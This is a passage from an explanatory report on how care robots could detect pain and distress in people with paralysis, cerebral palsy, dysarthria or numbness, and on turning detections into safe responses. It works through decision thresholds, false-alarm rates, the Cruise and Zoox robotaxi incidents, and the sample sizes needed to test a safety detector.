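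Training on the faces of people with facial paralysis helps networks recognize these patients' emotions. *A novel facial emotion recognition method for stress inference* used pictures of 45 patients showing six emotions. A network with no training on such patients was right 24% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Training it only on patients' faces raised its accuracy to 47%, and adding healthy people's faces raised it to 67%. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* reports that the final network was right for 72% of pictures of mild paralysis and 62% of pictures of severe paralysis. Both studies tested emotions rather than pain, so they give only a rough idea of how a pain detector would perform.

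A stroke can weaken one side of the face and take away speech. *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* found that hospital staff assessed pain inconsistently in patients who had trouble reporting it, and treated their pain differently from that of patients who could communicate normally. The study did not test a detector, but it suggests that hospital records would be a poor source of training labels for one.

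### Movements that resemble pain

Cerebral palsy can cause facial movements that resemble expressions of pain. Between 74% and 82% of people with the condition do have pain, so a detector can't simply ignore their grimaces.

*Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment* (Sabater-Gárriz, Gaya-Morey and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that filmed 53 adults with cerebral palsy during injections, muscle stretching and other care. The researchers trained ten networks on 2,583 pictures from three existing pain collections and tested them on 109 pictures of these adults. The best network was right 63% of the time. Four others recognised at least 80% of the pictures showing pain but no more than 20% of the pictures showing no pain.

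Those four networks may have learned nothing useful about these adults. A program that answered "pain" at random four times out of five, without using the picture, would also get 80% of the painful pictures and 20% of the painless ones right. On the ward where 20 of 1,000 transfers are painful, it would catch 16 of them and cause 784 false stops. The researchers suspect that the networks wrongly classified open mouths and exposed teeth as pain. Cerebral palsy explains only part of the poor results, because the networks reached at most about 70% even on new people from the original collections.

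The 63% measures agreement with two physiotherapists who coded the faces, because the group could collect only ten self-reports. The physiotherapists agreed well with each other about pain from stretching, which they see every day (an average of 0.83 across three scales, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well about pain from injections (0.52).

A detector can also miss pain in this group. Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues point out that some people with limited communication or movement smile or laugh when they are in pain. Tarkhan and colleagues' program would be especially likely to miss their pain, because it cuts the pain score by 30% when a face looks happy.

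### Unusual or late reactions

People with an intellectual disability may show pain at least as strongly as other people do. *Observing Pain in Individuals with Cognitive Impairment* describes a pilot study that applied the same kind of pressure to people with various cognitive impairments in five countries. People with an intellectual disability showed the strongest facial responses. All of these participants were from Israel, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the disability from that of the country. If their faces do respond more strongly, a threshold chosen for other people would detect more of their pain but might also cause more false stops.

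Autistic people differ widely in how they show pain and in what distresses them. One person may go quiet or start rocking instead of grimacing. Another may find the whine of a motor unbearable, or a light touch whose force is far below any pain limit. An error rate measured on people who grimace promptly doesn't apply to either person.

Late reactions also make it harder to tell whether the robot is the cause. The robot arm that Stiber, Taylor and Huang built responded to a facial reaction only if the arm had moved in the previous three seconds. If someone grimaced eight seconds after the arm stopped, the arm would do nothing. A longer window would catch this reaction, but the robot would also stop for more reactions it hadn't caused.

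### Speech that recognisers misread

Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and stroke can all cause dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial speech services on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria. It measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

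| Dysarthria | Word error rate, best service | Word error rate, worst service | Transcripts with no errors | Transcripts with 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9% | 7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 17.7% | 31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 51.8% | 68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The severity label doesn't predict how well a service will recognise a particular person's speech. Two speakers in the severe group had average error rates of 49% and 78%. All eight speakers wore microphones on their heads, so a robot listening from a metre away would probably make more errors.

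Transcription errors are especially dangerous when they hide the fact that someone spoke or reverse what the person said. Two services returned an empty transcript for 14 of the recordings of severe dysarthria. A robot that treated an empty transcript as silence would ignore someone who had just spoken. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini tended to leave words out, sometimes producing a fluent sentence without its most important words. If a service dropped the first word of "don't lift that arm", the robot would receive the instruction "lift that arm".

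Alsayegh and Masood tested only phrases of three or more words, so their figures don't show how often a recogniser would miss the single word "stop". Newer services may also do better, but progress has been slower for people with dysarthria. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that the lowest error rates fell threefold for dysarthric speech and fivefold for other speech between 2008 and 2023, so the ratio between the two grew by about two thirds. To help close the gap, the competition's organisers provided more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with disabilities.

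Another approach is to adapt a speech recogniser to one person. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites Project Euphonia, which greatly reduced errors by training models on recordings of a single speaker. It also found that the word error rate alone doesn't show whether a recogniser is useful to someone. For a robot, one wrong word in ten may not matter unless that word is "stop". To know when to stop, a robot needs to recognise only one agreed sound, such as a long vowel that the person can still make when tired or in pain. Staff could train a small detector on recordings of that sound.

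### Injury without pain

A spinal cord injury can remove feeling below the damaged level, and neuropathy (nerve damage) can remove it from the feet or hands. If someone can't feel 40% of their skin and injuries are equally likely anywhere on it, even a perfect distress detector would miss 40% of their injuries.

When people with a spinal cord injury at chest level or higher have another injury that they can't feel, their blood pressure sometimes rises dangerously, and they may sweat or get a pounding headache. This reaction is a medical emergency, so a blood pressure monitor could be useful, but it would miss the many injuries that don't trigger the reaction.

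Neuropathy can also make a numb foot burn at a light touch, so the person may complain about harmless contact but not notice a cut. Once a clinician has tested which areas have lost feeling, the robot's designers can set limits on pressure, time and temperature for those areas, and carers can check the skin after the robot has handled the person. Testers would have to compare the robot's reports with these skin checks to measure how often it misses harm in those areas, because asking the person would not reveal the injuries.

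### Checklists and personal profiles

Clinicians use behaviour checklists for people who can't describe their pain. The Non-Communicating Children's Pain Checklist covers signs such as moaning, being hard to comfort, and guarding part of the body. In the revised version, a parent or carer watches the child for two hours and rates each of 30 signs from 0 to 3. The adult version has 18 items in six groups: vocal sounds, emotional responses, facial expression, body language, protective movements, and physical signs. According to *Potential use of salivary TNF-α as a vaccine-induced pain biomarker*, the adult version can distinguish levels of pain in adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and the children's version is easy to use even for someone who doesn't know the child.

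These checklists give robot designers signs to look for, including several that a face camera would miss. Researchers can also use them to label recordings. But a score based on two hours of observation comes too late to stop a robot's arm. The labels would also be imperfect, since the physiotherapists in Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues' study agreed less closely on the adult checklist (0.55) than on facial coding (0.75).

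A personal profile describes the signs that one person shows. In the Disability Distress Assessment Tool, for example, carers describe how someone looks, sounds and behaves when content and when distressed. Here is part of an invented profile of a man with cerebral palsy, with settings that a robot could take from it:

| What his carers write | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| His mouth is usually open | Does not count an open mouth as a sign of pain |
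| His arms jerk at sudden noises | Checks for a noise before treating a jerk as pain |
| He laughs and arches his back when his hip hurts | Stops if he does both |
| He goes quiet when he is frightened | Does not take silence as consent |

The third line is especially useful because a detector trained on other people would probably classify his laughter as happiness. But carers can be wrong too. Parents of children with cerebral palsy sometimes overestimate or underestimate their children's pain, so the robot's makers should test the profile against recordings of the man. A vision-language model could take the profile as text, but it would need the same test.

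### How people show, report and read pain

Culture could affect a detector in three ways. People in one country may show the same pain more openly than people in another, they may rate it higher or lower, and observers from different countries may interpret the same face differently. To separate these effects, researchers could apply the same stimulus in two countries, record faces and ratings, and have observers from both countries judge all the recordings.

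A pilot study in five countries found that facial responses to pressure did not differ between people with dementia in Denmark, Germany and Spain, and that observers from different countries scored the faces very similarly. This is some evidence that people show and read pain in similar ways across countries. But a small pilot can miss moderate differences, and these three countries are all in Europe.

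In *Classification of elderly pain severity*, Gomutbutra, Kittisares and colleagues (2022) cite a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues that found similar facial expressions of pain among Westerners and Asians, but they caution that people may make the same movements more or less strongly at a given level of pain. Observers in different countries can also share a bias. In Liu and colleagues' deepfake study, the skin-colour gap was almost the same for Chinese workers as for workers on a US platform.

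The evidence on how people report pain is weaker. Gomutbutra and colleagues mention, but did not test, a stereotype that people in Asian countries are reserved about expressing pain. They also cite evidence that the presence of other people can change how much pain someone shows, so a patient may behave differently when alone with a robot than with a nurse in the room.

Gomutbutra and colleagues used a phone to film 255 older people with chronic pain in Chiang Mai, Thailand, for ten seconds each. OpenFace software measured their facial movements, and other programs used the measurements to classify the pain as mild, moderate or severe. The best program was right 58% of the time. Always answering "moderate" would have been right for 55% of the original group, but the researchers added synthetic cases to even out the three levels. In the detailed results, which seem to include those cases,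 the program correctly classified 87% of mild pain, 23% of moderate pain and 55% of severe pain. The paper also reports AUROC values of 0.41 to 0.51, which are about the same as guessing and hard to reconcile with those percentages.

PSPI had a correlation of only 0.12 with the Thai patients' own ratings, compared with just over 0.3 for shoulder patients. Culture may have contributed to the lower correlation, but the study had no comparison group from another country, and other explanations are at least as likely. The Thai patients had chronic pain, and Bi and colleagues also found almost no correlation in chronic pain patients. Age may also have affected OpenFace's accuracy. Gomutbutra and colleagues cite a study of older people in which only 54% of the software's detections of a lowered brow were correct. In the Delaware Pain Database, which has younger and more ethnically diverse faces,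 98% were correct.

Tarkhan and colleagues got much better results with surgical patients in Iran, which is further evidence that detectors don't fail on everyone outside Europe and North America. Setting a robot's threshold by nationality would therefore be hard to justify. Gomutbutra and colleagues suggest that learning each person's pattern may be more practical than relying on population data.

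### Checking whether a robot can read someone

Nurses have a recommended order for assessing pain in people with limited speech or understanding, which *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* describes. They ask the person first, then look for possible causes of pain, watch the person's behaviour, ask people who know them, and try a painkiller. Staff could adapt this order to check whether a robot can read someone before it handles them:

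1. Ask the person a few questions with known answers to find out how reliably they can respond. Agree on a stop signal, and have them try it 20 times, including while lying down and while someone holds their arm.
2. Record sore joints, areas without feeling, and the times when medication wears off.
3. Ask carers or relatives about the person's normal behaviour and any recent changes, as *Paramedic assessment of pain in the cognitively impaired adult patient* recommends. Use the answers to write a profile. If a clinician prescribes a painkiller and one of the signs then fades, it was probably a sign of pain.
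4. Record the person at rest and during painless care on several days. This shows how often the camera loses the face and how often each channel raises a false alarm.
5. Record care that is likely to hurt anyway, such as an injection or a necessary stretch. Nobody should cause pain just to test the detector. Compare each channel with the person's own answers or, if they can't answer, with the judgement of people who know them and haven't seen the detector's output.
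6. Repeat the check after a stroke, a change of medication or any other major change in health.

A short check can show that a channel doesn't work for someone, but it can't prove that the channel is reliable. If a detector catches all of *n* painful events, the miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten events without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 26%. After 30, it could be almost 10%.

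Suppose the woman with the arthritic shoulder reports pain during each of ten physiotherapy stretches. The camera detects it twice, and a sensor that measures her resistance detects it nine times. The robot should not treat her calm face as evidence that she is comfortable. Resistance is much more useful, but the sensor's true sensitivity for her could be as low as about 61%, so she also needs gentle limits on force and joint angle, and a squeeze bulb or another stop signal that she can use reliably. If no sensor works for someone and they can't use a stop signal, the robot should move them only slowly and with a carer watching, or a carer should do the job instead.

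## Turning a detection into a safe action

Suppose the robot's arm registers unexplained resistance as it turns the woman towards the edge of the bed. The software has to use that reading to estimate how likely it is that she is being hurt, decide whether the probability is high enough to act on, and choose a response. Even an accurate detector won't protect her if the robot responds in the wrong way.

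### Six responses

Robots commonly respond to trouble by stopping, so a robot with its hand on a hot stove would leave it there and keep burning. In *Why robots need reflexes*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, the roboticist Sami Haddadin calls this reaction rather mindless because the robot then stays where it is until a person steps in.

Stopping a robot when it detects pain can prolong the pain. If a robot is lifting a patient in a sling and a strap digs into her thigh, stopping leaves her hanging from the strap. It would be better to lower her gently onto the bed. Similarly, if a gripper has closed on a man's hand, a robot that holds its position keeps squeezing the hand.

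| Response | When it helps | When it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The evidence is weak and nothing is pressing hard | A strap is already digging in, so the pressure lasts longer |
| Hold still | The next movement would bend a sore joint further | The robot is squeezing a hand, or a patient is hanging in a sling |
| Release | The gripper has closed on a hand | The gripper is supporting the person's weight |
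| Back away | The arm is pressing on a shoulder | A cuff drags the person's arm along, or the way back crosses a drip line |
| Ask | The person is awake and there is time | The pain is sudden, or the person can't answer |
| Call a person | The robot can't solve the problem itself | The harm continues until someone comes |

Experiments on robots confirm that the best response depends on the kind of contact. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues (2023) tested two responses on a robot whose three jointed legs move a small platform. The robot either went limp, with its motors only offsetting gravity, or backed away. When the platform hit a fixed obstacle, going limp ended the contact in 34 milliseconds, while backing away took 74. But when a leg joint closed on an object, going limp did not free the object,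 probably because of leftover resistance in the motors, whereas backing away freed it in less than 110 milliseconds.

The robot therefore has to distinguish clamping from a collision, and a neural network did this correctly in 80% to 85% of test cases. As a fallback, the robot goes limp if the force reaches four times the level that triggered its first reaction. This limits the damage from a wrong choice, but it may not free a trapped hand, because going limp was the one response that failed to release the object.

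A reaction can also cause a new injury. *SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot of this type may back into its own legs, or into a position where its motors can no longer control it. The paper's improved version avoids both. It ended each of 72 test contacts in 25 to 275 milliseconds, with forces below the ISO/TS 15066 limits.

A humanoid that cuts its power may fall on the patient. In many earlier robots, a reflex takes over from the main controller until the danger has passed. According to *ReflexArc* (2026), this doesn't work for a humanoid, which needs its main controller for balance while it pulls its arm away. *ReflexArc* runs the reflex and the main controller together on the same joints and is designed to keep them from interfering with each other. ISO has a committee draft of safety requirements for self-balancing robots, but it covers industrial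 settings.

Unnecessary stops have already injured people on the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated sudden braking by Zoox's driverless cars. Its report, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concludes that the cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. In one case Zoox describes, a motorcycle came up quickly from behind. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car.

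### How likely harm must be

Let *p* be the probability that the person is being harmed, *C*_miss the cost of carrying on when they are, and *C*_stop the cost of stopping when they aren't. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. If a justified stop prevents the harm and costs nothing, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_stop. The robot should stop when

*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_stop

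which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_stop ÷ (*C*_stop + *C*_miss)

If missing a person's pain or distress is 50 times as bad as a false stop, the robot should stop once the probability of pain or distress reaches 1/51, or about 2%. A stop made right at that threshold has about a 98% chance of being groundless.

If a false stop counts as 1 and a miss as 50, a robot that never stopped in the earlier example of 1,000 transfers would have a total penalty of 1,000, because it would miss all 20 painful transfers. A robot that stopped every time would have a penalty of 980. One that followed the detector would have a penalty of 149, from 2 misses and 49 false stops. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 95% would barely reduce the penalty if specificity fell to 90%, because the 49 extra false stops would nearly offset the one miss avoided.

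The threshold also depends on how the robot would respond. If a response prevents only a share *e* of the harm, *e* × *C*_miss replaces *C*_miss in the formula. Suppose holding a patient still in a sling prevents half the harm, and doing so needlessly costs 10 because it frightens her. The threshold rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 25), or 29%. When the detector in the example raises an alarm, the chance of pain is 27%, so holding her still would be slightly worse than carrying on. But if lowering her onto the bed prevents 90% of the harm and costs only 4 when unnecessary, the threshold for lowering her is about 8%, and the robot should do so.

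The figure of 50 is a judgment of how bad pain is compared with an interruption, and engineers can't measure it as they would a force. Patients and carers are better placed to make that judgment than a programmer. The figure should be higher for someone with brittle bones.

The rule needs a true probability, which a detector's score usually isn't. Many developers train their networks on equal numbers of painful and painless examples. Even if such a network's scores are accurate for that mixture, they are far too high on a ward where only 2% of transfers hurt. The correction is

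odds on the ward = odds from the score × (odds of pain on the ward ÷ odds of pain in training)

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 20/980 gives odds of about 0.08, or a probability of 7.5%. A score of 50% becomes 2%. Developers can check the result by collecting many cases with similar corrected scores and counting how many were painful.

### False alarms over ten minutes

If a robot checks for harm every second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten minutes is

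1 − 0.999^600 = 45%

Such a robot would make about 22 false stops in a day with six hours of hands-on care. To bring the chance of a false stop down to 5% per ten minutes, the designers would need less than one false alarm per 11,000 seconds.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which means waiting for several positive readings before acting. Suppose a weaker detector raises a false alarm in 1% of painless seconds and detects 80% of painful ones, again with independent errors.

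| The robot acts after | Chance of a false stop in ten painless minutes | Chance of catching a three-second wince | Average time to act if the pain continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 positive second | 99.8% | 99% | 1.3 s |
| 2 in a row | 6% | 77% | 2.8 s |
| 3 in a row | 0.06% | 51% | 4.8 s |

If the robot waits for three seconds of positive detections before stopping, it almost eliminates false stops but misses half of the short winces. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would also travel nearly half a metre before it reacted to lasting pain.

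Smoothing helps less in practice than in the table, because errors cluster. If a face detector mistakes talking for pain, it may be wrong for ten seconds in a row, and a three-second rule won't prevent a needless stop.

Smoothing delays force signals much less. Mohammad and Schappler's robot smoothed its force estimate over about 50 milliseconds and still detected collisions with its platform within 40 milliseconds. Designers can therefore use smoothing that is heavy for a force signal, and the robot can still react quickly to a sudden press.

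With slower signals, the robot can match its response to the strength of the evidence. It could slow down after one positive second and hold still after two. In the example, it would slow down needlessly about six times in ten minutes, which a patient might barely notice. The arm would also cover less distance while the software waited for confirmation.

### When staff stop responding

False alarms also contribute to alarm fatigue, in which nurses who hear too many alarms become less sensitive to them. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care were false or clinically insignificant, and reports that staff may hear up to 1,000 in a shift.

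Some staff respond to false alarms by weakening the safeguard. *The Effect of Alarm Fatigue on the Tendency to Make Medical Errors* describes nurses silencing alarms, turning down the volume, delaying their response because they assume the alarm is wrong, and clearing alarms without checking the patient. Staff have even more reason to disable a robot's harm detector, because a false stop interrupts their work. Comparable figures for care robots are lacking, so the hospital evidence is only a guide.

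The threshold rule leaves out this effect because it counts the harm of each false stop separately. A false stop may also make staff slower to respond to the next alarm. If so, it does more harm than the rule includes, and the best threshold is higher.

Frequent alarms seem to slow staff's response to low-severity alarms more than to high-severity ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 monitor alarms recorded at three Swedish hospitals. The two busier departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An additional 24 alarms per hour would increase the delay by about 5 seconds for low-severity alarms but only 0.2 seconds for high-severity ones. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to the alarms they considered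 serious, which is a good reason for a robot to reserve its most urgent alarm for rare events.

Even 11 seconds is a long time for a robot arm to press on a sore shoulder, and a quarter of the high-severity alarms took more than 33 seconds to get a response. So a robot that calls for help has to do something safe while it waits.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training, including how to set alarms for each patient, reduced both alarm fatigue and false alarms. It also reports that nurses often keep the default settings, so a robot's makers shouldn't count on staff to change them. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* lists confusion about what triggered an alarm as one cause of alarm fatigue. A robot could display the reason for its alarm, such as "resistance at left shoulder", so that the nurse knows where to look.

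### When the detector cannot tell

Besides "harm" and "no harm", a detector needs a third output, "cannot tell", for moments such as when its camera is blocked.

Under the threshold rule, the robot shouldn't respond to "cannot tell" as it does to "no harm". If the robot has no information about the woman, the probability that the transfer hurts her is still the ward's 2%, which is just above the threshold of 1/51. If the software has failed to detect her face because she is grimacing, as FaceReader often did with generated faces, the probability is higher. In either case, carrying on at full speed is hard to justify.

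The software in the Regina study could not use 35% of the video frames, so a robot that stopped for each lost frame would hardly move. Slower or supervised operation is a better default than stopping. For example, the robot could ignore a gap of half a second, slow down after two seconds, and then ask the woman how she is. If she doesn't answer and no other sensor is working, it could put her in a stable position and call a carer. It should do so sooner when the contact is forceful or she can't use a stop signal. If the detector can't get a usable reading from her before the transfer begins, the robot should wait until a carer is there to watch.

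### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted technical investigation by the engineering firm Exponent.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the taxi's lane when a Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her back into the taxi's path.

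| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened | What the taxi's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit the pedestrian | Both of them, but no conflict with the taxi's own path |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the taxi's lane, when the taxi was about 6.5 m from the point of impact | An object that it tracked only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | The taxi began to brake and steer right | Occupied space ahead |
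| 0 s | The front bumper hit her at about 30 km/h | A side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second | An unacceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 s | It moved off with her underneath | A manoeuvre to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slipped as her body resisted the movement | A loss of traction |
| 5.8 s | The wheels had turned by different amounts | A fault that required a stop |
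| 8.8 s | It came to rest | |

The taxi dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, because of two errors. First, the software misjudged where the taxi had been hit. It relied on her tracked position just before impact, when the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. It therefore placed her beside the taxi and classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. Second, the taxi's map marked the edge of that lane wrongly, so although the taxi was already in the lane, the software looked for another place to stop.

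According to Exponent, after a collision the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so the dragging was not caused by a failure to recognise the woman as human. The software classified her correctly but got the location wrong. The investigators found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Cruise's cars had a scale of five degraded states, from needing a service to stopping immediately in the lane, but it dealt with malfunctions. The published description of the collision detector lists four possible impact locations (front, rear, left and right) and no option for "unknown".

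A camera on the taxi's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not track them. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. In terms of the threshold rule, the designers may have given too much weight to the drawbacks of standing still. After a taxi hits something that might be a person, the probability of harm is high enough to justify blocking a street for a few minutes.

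Koopman and Exponent also disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculates that the taxi would have prevented it by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, but says the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman replies that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had reacted as soon as the woman entered its lane. That would have required an instant reaction, but braking slightly later could still have made the impact less severe.

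Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that with the updated collision detector the taxi "would have remained stationary", but does not explain how the new version decides what to do. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had suspended the company's driverless permits before the recall. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025).

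### Starting again

In a related case in May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped or very slow car could lose track of someone lying right next to it and start driving. Zoox updated the software on its 270 vehicles within two weeks.

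A care robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it stops because the woman grimaces, and she then turns her face into the pillow. The detector no longer reports pain, but she may still be in pain. Once the robot has stopped for suspected harm, it should need positive evidence, such as her answer or a carer's approval, before it continues.

*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot arm that enters such a waiting state after a protective reaction and stays there until someone pushes it with a force of more than 10 N. This is convenient for a technician at a workbench, but a patient might push that hard to get the arm off her shoulder, and the robot would then resume its task. A bedside robot needs a restart signal that nobody would give by accident or in pain.

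## Testing a detector on which safety depends

Cruise and Zoox discovered errors in their software through accidents on public roads, but the makers of a bedside robot can measure how often its detector misses harm before an accident happens. They first have to decide which events count and how fast the robot must react, then who takes part, how to score the recordings, and how many events each group needs. Finally, they have to check whether the complete robot protects people as well as the detector's results suggest. They should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because it is easy to find reasons to excuse a miss afterwards.

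### The event and the permitted delay

A safety function is a part of a machine's control whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping on contact. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, lists what the specification of a safety function should contain. The list includes the trigger, the reaction, the safe state, the reaction time and the behaviour after an error. For the woman with the arthritic shoulder, the specification might look like this:

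| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The arm is causing pain that would make her want it to stop |
| Reaction | The arm backs off her shoulder and keeps supporting her back |
| Safe state | She is lying down or sitting with support, and nothing presses on the shoulder |
| Reaction time | Half a second from the start of the pain until the pressure drops |
| After an error | The robot slows down, asks her how she is and calls a carer |

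The choice of reference standard determines how the trigger is worded. The time limit, here half a second, should depend on how quickly the harm grows. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 5 cm in that time, which may be tolerable for a press on a sore joint. A strap that slowly digs into a thigh might allow several seconds. The limit should be based on the woman's safety, though designers may be tempted to set it at whatever their detector can manage.

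The half second has to be counted from when the pain starts, even if her face changes later. Her reaction takes up part of that time, and sensing, computing, sending the command and braking have to fit into the rest. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) drew up such a time budget for a humanoid at a conveyor. They labelled each entry as specified, configured or measured, which makes it easy to see how much of a budget comes from data sheets.

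### People the detector has not met

The studies of newborn babies showed that accuracy falls when a detector is tested on new people. Results from outside pain research suggest that the drop can be large. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) tried to detect Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people. When they split the recordings at random, so that the same people's voices appeared in both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.892. When they put all of each person's recordings in either training or testing, it was 0.780. The two versions also differed in how they weighted patients and healthy people, which may explain a little of the gap. *LDR-Net*, a program that reads drivers' facial expressions, was right 99.1% of the time with a random split but 86.2% on new people.

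Test data can also leak into a detector through its settings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 gene measurements from each of 59 people and picked out the most informative ones. The AUROC was 0.711 when they used only the training group's diagnoses to pick them, but 0.998 when they used everyone's. A developer who tries twenty alarm thresholds on the test recordings and keeps the best makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. *Efficient Leakage-Free Neural Architecture Search under Leave-One-Subject-Out Evaluation* (2026) describes a search for better network designs that excluded each test person's data from both the search and the training. On the BioVid heat-pain recordings, the search raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.4%.

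A new care home differs from the one that supplied a detector's training data in its lighting, beds and routines as well as its residents. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) recommends a stricter test for programs that detect facial movements, which is to leave a whole collection of videos out of training and test on it, one collection at a time. The collections differ a great deal, with coders marking a lowered brow in 2.2% of the UNBC shoulder-pain data and 20.3% of another collection. For a robot, the equivalent is a test in care homes that supplied no training data.

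After developers have studied a detector's misses and corrected it, they need to test it on new people, because they have in effect trained it on the old ones. Having a separate team run the tests can guard against this overlap between training and testing. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, suggests that independent teams, or even independent organisations, develop and test the software.

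### Events instead of frames

Suppose testers record 100 painful presses of three seconds each, at 25 frames per second, and allow the detector one second to respond. Here are three invented detectors:

| What the detector flags | Painful frames flagged | Presses caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame of 60 presses, none of the other 40 | 60% | 60 |
| The last 1.8 seconds of every press | 60% | 0 |
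| The first 0.6 seconds of every press | 20% | 100 |

The third detector has by far the worst frame score, yet it is the only one that would protect everybody. Testers should therefore count each press once and check whether the detector responded within the permitted delay. An alarm that began before the press shouldn't count, because otherwise a detector that sounds constantly would score 100%. A "cannot tell" should count as a catch only if the robot then does something that relieves the pain. Testers also have to include the moments when the camera loses the face, which Rezaei and colleagues removed from their videos before measuring accuracy.

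False stops should be reported as a rate per hour of painless care. To keep the chance of a false stop in ten minutes to 5%, the robot must average no more than one false stop about every 3.25 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take nearly ten hours of painless care without a false stop, or longer if false stops cluster.

### From 300 events to 1,100

The formula for checking a detector on one person also gives the number of painful events this test needs. If the detector catches all of *n* independent painful events, with *n* above about 30, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing that a detector misses less than 1% of painful events therefore takes about 300 events without a miss. If it misses one, the testers need about 470 events in total, and if it misses two, they need about 630.

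A good detector can easily fail the smaller test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 events. Testers who expect a few misses should plan a larger test from the start, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding events until the result looks good.

The 300 events also have to be independent, and ten winces from one man are not. If the detector misses his first, it will probably miss others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the sample that a study needs. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual formula, which in this case becomes

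design effect = 1 + (events per person − 1) × correlation within a person

With ten events per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The test then needs about 1,100 events from 110 people.

| Painful events per person | Design effect | Events needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 390 | 195 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,110 | 111 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 4,710 | 94 |

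Recording more events from the same people soon stops helping. The test needs at least 90 people (0.3 × 300), however many events each person contributes.

The 0.3 is an assumption that can't be checked if the test records no misses. Suppose one person in 100 has a face and voice that the detector can never read, and the detector catches everyone else's pain. Its miss rate is then 1%, just too high to pass. But a sample of 111 people has a 33% chance of including no such person, in which case the detector would pass. When a few people account for most of the misses, the number of people tested matters more than the number of events, so the safe choice is to test 300 people.

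Few detectors in published studies would come near a 1% miss rate. To show a miss rate below 10%, testers need about a tenth as many events, or 110 with the same clustering. But those events could come from only 11 people, too few to represent any group.

### Every group, and the worst one

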